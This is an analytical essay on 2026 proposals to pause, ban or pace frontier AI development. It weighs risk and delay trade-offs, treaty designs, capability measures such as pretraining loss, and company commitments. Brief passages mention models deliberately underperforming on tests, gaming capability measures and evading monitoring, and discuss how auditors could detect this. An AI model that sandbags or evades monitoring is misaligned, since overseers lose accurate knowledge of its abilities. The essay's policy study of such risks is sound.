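So far, this second effect seems weak. In March 2023, more than 1,000 researchers and technology experts called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. They did not get one, and no catastrophe followed. Three years later, support for slowing down was greater than ever. Amodei thinks the 2023 proposal made little sense, but he still made a proposal of his own in 2026. An actual pause might do more damage than an ignored call for one, because people would lose money and services.

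*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) distinguishes the ability to restrain AI development from the ability to track how risky it is. A government that is good at restraining development but bad at tracking risk may well pause at the wrong time. This is a reason to build model-testing capacity before a pause, although, as Gan's figures suggested, starting a little early does less harm than starting too late.

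Bostrom also warns of "safety theater", in which companies complete paperwork that does nothing to reduce the real dangers. The AI Futures Project sees a similar problem in its own proposal for limits on risk. Companies would press the assessors to call their models safe, and a badly run system could crowd out rules that are harder to manipulate. Companies could also make their models deliberately underperform in tests. The project thinks auditors could probably detect this, for instance by giving a model extra training on the tested tasks to reveal its full ability.

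A campaign for a pause could backfire if some supporters became violent, or if AI companies responded by playing down the risks and cutting funds for safety research. Bostrom adds that even a failed campaign might help, since governments may fund safety research as a more acceptable alternative to a pause.

### Whether a pause would ever end

A short pause could become permanent if the launch is repeatedly postponed. Bostrom compares this to someone who decides to swim but hesitates at the edge of the cold water. Ordinary discounting of the future would explain the hesitation only at a rate of about 50 percent a minute. The people who decide when to launch superintelligence could likewise set a date and then put it off each time it arrives.

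Postponement could also continue even if no one's preferences were inconsistent. Suppose the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, and would prefer to wait a few decades. After those decades, their young and healthy successors will have their own reasons to wait. Competition would probably prevent this if several developers could each decide to launch. Bostrom worries more about a single dominant developer or an international body with broad control over the launch date.

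wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, gives an economic reason why AI development might not restart. On this account, progress depends on better chips, which come with general technological progress, and on rising investment, which depends on momentum and the mood of the markets. Investors take fright easily, so a pause "probably equals an AI winter", a period in which funding dries up.

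Markets might well react badly to a pause. The Economist estimated, according to The Indian Express, that a fall in AI shares as large as the dotcom crash would wipe out 8 percent of American household wealth. Bostrom fears that a recession could also make people more pessimistic and more inclined to fight over limited resources. But a pause that let companies keep selling existing models would leave them with income, and investors could return once the pause ended. Companies laid too much fibre-optic cable before the dotcom crash, and that cable later made internet access cheap. AI chips are a less durable investment because they become outdated within years.

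Even if wolajacy is right about investors, the result would be a long delay rather than a permanent stop. In Gan's scenario, computing power grows 16-fold in two years. If investment stopped growing and computing power per dollar doubled every two years, the same growth would take eight years. That would be too long for many people who are now old or sick.

Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks there is little risk that AI development, once paused, would not restart for an extremely long time, because people are unlikely to forget about superintelligence if it is as good as its supporters say. She compares the worry to that of a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames for fear of never being warm again. She finds the opposing view so strange that she admits she may be missing something.

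The temporary stops of 2026 offer some support for Grace. The government let Anthropic's models back on the market after 20 days, and OpenAI paused training for only a few weeks. But both stops ended while rivals were still competing, and a global ban would remove that pressure. Public hostility could also make a ban harder to end. Bostrom thinks a moratorium is more likely to become permanent if it results from a political movement that stigmatises the idea of superintelligence. According to Noahpinion, Senator Sanders was drafting a bill in September that included 20-year prison sentences for working on superintelligence.

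A small chance of a permanent ban may be worth accepting. Suppose a pause lowers the launch risk from 20 to 10 percent, and a permanent ban is as bad as extinction. On the impersonal view, the pause is worthwhile if its chance of becoming permanent is below 11 percent. If the pause instead lowers the risk from 50 to 25 percent, the limit is 33 percent.

Grace also argues that the stakes of regulating AI too much are "minuscule" compared with those of regulating it too little. This claim is easier to defend if future generations count. For people alive today, a mistaken delay could do great harm. If a year's delay causes 24 million deaths at first and the number falls by 5 percent a year, as in the earlier example, a needless ten-year delay causes nearly 200 million. But lowering the risk of extinction by ten percentage points saves more than 800 million lives on average. In this example,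 regulating too little is still the worse mistake, but only by a factor of about four.

### Three kinds of pause

How a pause is likely to fail depends on who pauses. Bostrom compares a pause by a leading developer, which uses up its lead on extra precautions, with a moratorium by one government and an international prohibition.

| Type of pause | How long it could last | Failures it invites | Failures it makes less likely |
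|---|---|---|---|
| The leader uses up its lead | Until a competitor catches up | Too little time for safety work | Abuse of state power, a permanent ban |
| One government's moratorium | Until the government lifts it or fears a foreign rival | Foreign rivals overtaking, military exemptions, bureaucracy | Domestic rivals overtaking |
| An international prohibition | Indefinitely | Cheating, conflict over accusations, a permanent ban, excessive global powers | Foreign rivals overtaking, military exemptions |

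Bostrom finds the first option relatively attractive because it needs no new agency and ends by itself. But the pause can last only as long as the developer's lead, and he says it is unclear who is ahead and that any lead is a few months. If safety research takes years, this kind of pause cannot be enough on its own.

A pause by one company could lead to a longer one. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) proposes that one company stop capability research, move its staff to alignment and product work, and resume training if other companies do not follow. The company would risk only part of its lead, and it could define the pause in terms of its own teams and projects, which is much easier than agreeing on a definition with other companies. The blogger Scott Alexander had argued against unilateral pauses. Irving replies that getting a company to promise to pause if others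 do is not necessarily easier than getting it to pause alone, because the company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals.

A government can make all its domestic companies stop at once, so that none has to stop before its domestic rivals. Instead of banning development, it could also allow it once a system meets safety standards. Bostrom thinks this might be better in theory, but that regulators would struggle to define the standards precisely enough. The AI Futures Project would let the US government loosen its limit on risk if China sped up. That would protect the American lead, but it would allow more danger when competition was greatest.

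An international agreement would deal with the foreign rival directly, which is why Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) calls a joint regime with China essential to the AI Futures Project's longer-term plan. One expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks such a deal could be even harder to reach than Cold War nuclear arms treaties. If the agreement were weak, it would leave development to the countries least willing to cooperate. Making it stricter would also make it more likely to become permanent.

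Bostrom suggests a more limited agreement if American and Chinese projects are level as they approach dangerous capabilities. Both countries would suspend large training runs for a fixed period, and inspectors would check that their biggest AI data centres were idle. In the race model, competitors take the fewest precautions on their own when they are level, so a verified agreement could help most then. The fixed period makes a permanent ban less likely, and inspectors would have to watch only the largest sites.

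## Proposals for bans, pauses and slower development

Proposals from 2025 and 2026 range from a permanent ban on superintelligence to a two-week wait before a new model can be used to help build the next one. Longer delays are harder to justify because more people die in the meantime. The table shows how high the risk of an immediate launch must be for a delay to improve the average living person's chance of reaching a good outcome. It assumes that 0.8 percent of people die each year for the first ten years, and that a quarter die within thirty years.

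| Length of delay | Research removes 1 percent of the risk a year | 10 percent a year | 50 percent a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 45 percent | 7 percent | 1.6 percent |
| 10 years | 47 percent | 11 percent | 8 percent |
| 30 years | 56 percent | 26 percent | 25 percent |

The launch risk that would justify a delay is much lower if future generations count. If progress cuts that risk by 10 percent a year and the background extinction risk is 0.1 percent a year, a ten-year delay is worthwhile at any initial launch risk above 1.5 percent.

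A delay can be better than launching at once and still be too long. If the risk starts at 30 percent and research halves it every year, waiting thirty years is slightly better for living people than not waiting, but waiting about five years is much better than either.

### Bans

The Statement on Superintelligence calls for a ban until there is scientific consensus and public support, but it doesn't specify who would enforce the ban or how to determine whether those two conditions have been met.

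In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, it would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal regulations are in place. When the pause ended would depend on Congress rather than on any scientific result, and Congress could end it by passing weak rules. As an American law, the act would not bind Chinese developers.

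Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide halt, and researchers at their organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), have drafted a treaty for one. Under it, countries led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs, track AI chips and outlaw research that brings superintelligence closer. The halt would last until developers could build superintelligence safely. The drafters accept that it would be costly for industry and financial markets. All three proposals go much further than the open letter of March 2023, which asked only for a six-month pause.

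For anyone as certain of disaster as Yudkowsky and Soares, decades of waiting make sense even if research is very slow. If the risk starts at 99 percent and falls by 1 percent a year, a thirty-year halt raises the average living person's chance of a good outcome from 1 to about 20 percent. But if the risk is 5 percent, the median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, a thirty-year halt leaves living people worse off at every rate of progress in the table. Such a halt could still be right for future generations if research made steady progress.

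A permanent ban is right only if the risk would stay too high no matter how much researchers learned. On Bostrom's assumptions, the risk is too high for people alive today if it exceeds 97 percent, or 33 percent if superintelligence would add only 20 years to their lives. A later Congress could repeal Sanders and Casar's ban, so it might work more like a long pause.

### A treaty that lasts until 2040

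*AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, is a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence, so that it arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The project offers the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. Most progress comes from companies adding chips, while the two governments hold back better algorithms. They do this partly by making research ideas public, which gives companies less reason to pay for discoveries that their rivals will get for free.

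A critic on LessWrong thinks publication is the wrong method because, if somebody found an algorithm efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware, publication would give it to everyone. The critic would rather limit such research to people with security clearances and punish anyone who spread the results. Kokotajlo replied that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, though he is open to stricter rules with enough political support. Another commenter said officials from both countries would still learn the secret, and each government could then use it without telling the other.

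One person who worked on the scenario would prefer to restrict chips heavily and let research on algorithms continue, though the restrictions would slow it. This approach might gain 15 to 30 years. It would also leave fewer chips for running existing models.

A ten-year delay makes sense when the risk at launch is well above 10 percent and research is making steady progress. The AI Futures Project's example, a 75 percent risk if development continues at full speed, meets the first condition. If research removes only 1 percent of the risk a year, the delay is still worthwhile at a starting risk of 75 percent, but not at 40 percent. The delay must also last the full ten years for everyone, so the plan depends on China.

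### Rules for pacing

The employees who signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter in July 2026 asked for the means to slow down, without proposing a limit or a date. Fist and Khan report in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* that OpenAI's and Anthropic's official accounts posted support. Altman told an interviewer the same day that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". Almost any view of the risk justifies this request, because preparing to slow down means giving up little compared with slowing down.

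IFP, the think tank where Fist and Khan work, proposes slowing automated AI research only if it crosses certain danger thresholds, and only until it is safe enough to continue. IFP has not set the thresholds. It wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, to write guidelines and have a budget of at least $84 million a year. It also wants a data centre where outsiders could verify what the chips are doing.

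This approach fits someone who is unsure about the launch risk and expects better evidence soon. Its weakness is that when it is time to act, people may still disagree about whether companies have crossed a threshold. In August 2026 Epoch AI's tests showed no recent acceleration in AI progress. Then METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic from the inside. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, reports METR's finding that, as of October, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Sceptics replied that Anthropic's spending on chips had grown even faster, which could explain the improvement without any help from AI systems doing research.

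The AI Futures Project suggests that the US government start with a full pause on new capabilities, without waiting for certainty about a threshold, and then replace the pause with one of two rules. One is the nine-month rule for models that help with AI research. The other requires each company to use at least 70 percent of its computing power for customers and at least 25 percent for safety research, which leaves at most 5 percent for building more capable models.

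Companies could cheat by calling capability research safety research. Auditors would find it hard to tell the two apart, so companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from their safety share. A company that used its safety share for capability research would then be giving that research to its competitors. The safety share would start at about 5 percent, so little would be lost if the rule failed. Companies would also have to agree not to train on customers' data, since they could otherwise use their customers to produce training material.

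The project's preferred final stage is a cap on each company's risk, for example 1 percent a month. Its members call that level of risk "enormously high". American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour, and an air crash is a far smaller disaster. Such a high cap makes sense only to people who think the risk would be much higher without it.

### Amodei's two essays

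In September 2026 Amodei proposed three steps. Each frontier company would admit outside evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on limits with their governments' help, and those governments would then try to coordinate with China. In November he added five principles for a law. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* gives the details:

- Companies assess the risks whenever they start to train a frontier model or use it internally, as well as before release.
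- Government agencies or licensed testers examine the models, and regulators can block a release, a training run or internal use.
- Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
- A much more capable new model may not help develop its successors for 60 to 90 days, except in safety work. A qualified agency can extend the wait.
- An agency such as CAISI sets capability thresholds that companies may not pass without matching improvements in safety.

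Amodei gives no values for the thresholds, so nobody can tell how much the last principle would slow development. The length of tasks that AI models can do doubles about every four months, so the newest model can do tasks 1.4 to 1.7 times as long as a model 60 to 90 days older can, and 4.8 times as long as one nine months older. Amodei's wait of 60 to 90 days would therefore give companies much better research assistants than the AI Futures Project's nine-month rule would.

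Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI calls the waiting periods "too fast" and thinks progress could still accelerate dramatically. At the current pace, he seems to be right. But a fixed wait holds companies back more as progress speeds up. If the length of tasks AI can do doubled every month, a 90-day wait would limit companies' assistants to tasks about an eighth as long as the newest model could do. This fits Amodei's comparison of the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, described in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

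Amodei's plan is the right choice if careful work can make the launch risk small within months or a few years, and if a longer delay would forgo large benefits. He believes both. He rejects the picture of AI as a throw of "grim cosmic dice" and says developers can make the risks very small. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. Zvi also wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every country joined, which would show whether he opposes a pause mainly because of China or would want to continue anyway.

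Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project make the more basic objection that nobody knows how to reliably tell how dangerous a model could become. They argue that official approval might therefore only make dangerous development look legitimate. If they are right, a regulator should rely less on judging each model and more on rules that apply whatever the tests find, such as limits on computing power.

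### What to measure

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would rise as developers showed that their safeguards were good enough. A week earlier, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Pachocki had suggested a way to measure capability.

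Developers first train a model to predict text, a stage called pretraining. They then test it on text it has not seen, divided into N tokens, which are words or parts of words. If the model gave probability p_i to the token that actually came next, its loss is

L = −(1/N) · Σ ln p_i

Perplexity is e^L, where L is the loss, and lower is better for both. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's main test, so it typically gave the correct token a probability of 37 percent. A recent model began to solve important open problems in mathematics at a loss of about 0.76, or 47 percent. Pachocki expects more powerful new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but does not know what they will be. He proposes that developers agree not to go below a certain loss until they reach a milestone in monitoring AI, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

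Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replies for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomes the idea of shared measures but points out that loss depends only on pretraining. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for solving problems, which can make it far more capable without changing its loss. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports his figures for four OpenAI models, with scores from a capability index that combines many tests.

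| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the most capable of the four. Kaplan has two further objections, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). Developers could change their training methods so that a model's loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable. They might also rely more on reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce unintended behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

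Pachocki had already acknowledged that loss doesn't measure progress made after pretraining. He would use it anyway because capability tests can detect only the abilities somebody thought to test, while a falling loss can be a sign of abilities that nobody expects. Both arguments are good, and they support using both kinds of measure. Kaplan would also track how well models evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research.

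Limits on computing power have a similar problem. Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 calculations, and many with far fewer. A cap at that level would not have restricted them. A treaty limiting the size of training runs would therefore have to lower its limits as developers became more efficient.

OpenAI's proposal is well suited to a situation where the danger comes mainly from reaching new levels of capability (step risk) and monitoring improves quickly. If nobody ever reached the milestone, the limit would become a ban. Altman and Brockman seem to accept this, since they say they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

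### The case for continuing at speed

President Donald Trump has rejected a slowdown. "Whoever wins super intelligence wins," he said in September, adding that there would probably be no second place, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, signed the same voluntary safety accord as several AI developers, but it does not require anyone to slow down. Nvidia has an interest in continued growth because companies use its chips to train frontier models. It would lose much less from a rule that moved chips from training to serving customers than from a limit on new data centres.

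Hyperdimensional says that people have long used technologies to improve those same technologies, as when iron tools help to make more iron, and that AI researchers have long used AI. It argues that fear of runaway self-improvement could lead governments to treat this ordinary practice as harmful. They might then block medical progress and ignore the effects on economic growth and national security. The essay compares this to environmentalists who began by opposing carbon emissions and ended up opposing energy use, even though people who use more energy tend to be richer and healthier.

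The strongest case for speed combines this with doubts about safety research. If research removes only 1 percent of the risk a year, an immediate launch is better for people alive today if the risk is below about 45 percent. A year's delay might also lead to tens of millions of deaths. If a rival with fewer precautions launches first, the delay does not reduce the risk. Someone who accepts all of this should oppose every proposal described so far except the least burdensome preparations.

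But each part of the argument is open to doubt. The lives depend on a cure for ageing being found and reaching patients, and there is no better evidence that safety progress will be slow than that it will be fast. Even the OpenAI employee wants laws worldwide to keep humans in practical control of AI development. Amodei's waiting period is meant to do the same, so the employee and Amodei disagree mainly about how much AI can help while humans stay in control.

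The argument about rivals is strongest against a long American pause. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American companies, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow them closely. If this is right, Chinese progress depends partly on American progress, so limits on American companies would reduce their lead but seem unlikely to eliminate it. If American companies instead kept developing models but released them six months later, Chinese developers would have to wait about six months longer for new models to learn from.

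### China, competitors and the public

Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Beijing called Amodei's first essay a "Cold War playbook". The state-run *Global Times* accused its supporters of using "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies" to hold China back. The accusation is partly accurate. Amodei asks for cooperation with China but also, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* notes, for tighter restrictions on the chips and chipmaking equipment it can buy. The restrictions make it easier for American companies to slow down alone, but they give China less reason to trust an agreement.

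Critics say that the leading companies want rules to shut out competitors. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that companies with large legal teams would write the rules and "close the club behind them". Amodei's proposed law would apply only to frontier companies, so it would exempt small businesses that build on existing models. But it would cover a new company that tried to reach the frontier, which would have less money for audits than Anthropic has. The criticism is therefore weak when applied to small companies in general, but reasonable for the few that might challenge the leaders.

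Anthropic's lobbying is better evidence about its motives. Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI says the company has supported only one federal bill, an industry draft from October. The bill would have overridden some state AI laws and let the government block dangerous models only when they threatened imminent catastrophic harm. In his essay, published the next month, Amodei asks for nearly the opposite. He wants federal rules that states can exceed and regulators who can stop a training run, and he says he will make passing such a law one of his top priorities. Bullock predicts that Anthropic will in practice continue to oppose strong laws.

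Two-thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast, according to 80,000 Hours, and the view is common in both parties. This is good evidence of unease, but not of support for any particular proposal, because someone who wants a permanent ban and someone who wants a few more weeks of testing could both hold this view. To find out how many people would choose a long delay, pollsters would need to mention the drawbacks, such as a ten-year wait for new cures.

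### Commitments and actions

Companies and governments have promised more than they have done.

| Subject | Promised or proposed | Done by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI promised employee-like access | Anthropic has admitted six METR staff, and OpenAI has agreements with four organisations |
| Slower training | OpenAI proposes common limits | OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks, and Anthropic has postponed its next one by at least six |
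| A wait before new models help with research | Amodei wants 60 to 90 days by law | Anthropic waits 14 days |
| Federal law | Sanders and Casar's bill, Amodei's five principles | Neither is law |
| Coordination with China | Amodei's third step | The White House has taken steps towards a hotline for reporting incidents |

The broadest promise is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, signed by the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and by Brockman for OpenAI. They agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor and put a board committee in charge. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that it creates no legal requirements. It sets no common testing method and names no common auditor, according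 to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign.

Embedding evaluators in AI companies is the most useful step so far, because nobody can enforce a limit without knowing what the companies do internally. METR's study of how fast Anthropic is progressing shows what such access can reveal, but Anthropic removed a good deal of data from the public version, making the result harder for others to check. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI can also redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication. Zvi concludes that neither company provides the full employee-like access it promised, partly because both have trade secrets to protect.

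Anthropic's six-week delay is weak but real evidence that the company is willing to slow down. It has moved dozens of engineers from capability work to safety and security, and more than 100 other employees will follow, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). It has also fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems. Smaller-scale research continues, which will offset some of the delay. If research removes 10 percent of the risk a year, a six-week delay would lower a 20 percent risk by only about a quarter of a percentage point. At the much faster rate in Gan's model, the reduction would be about two points.

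Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that outsiders did not know the original start date or when training would begin. Anthropic had also told investors about a delay of more than a month in October, before the essay presented it as an example to other companies. The earlier disclosure makes the delay more likely to be genuine, since a false statement to investors carries legal risk. But Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough to resume, and its competitors have not promised to wait.
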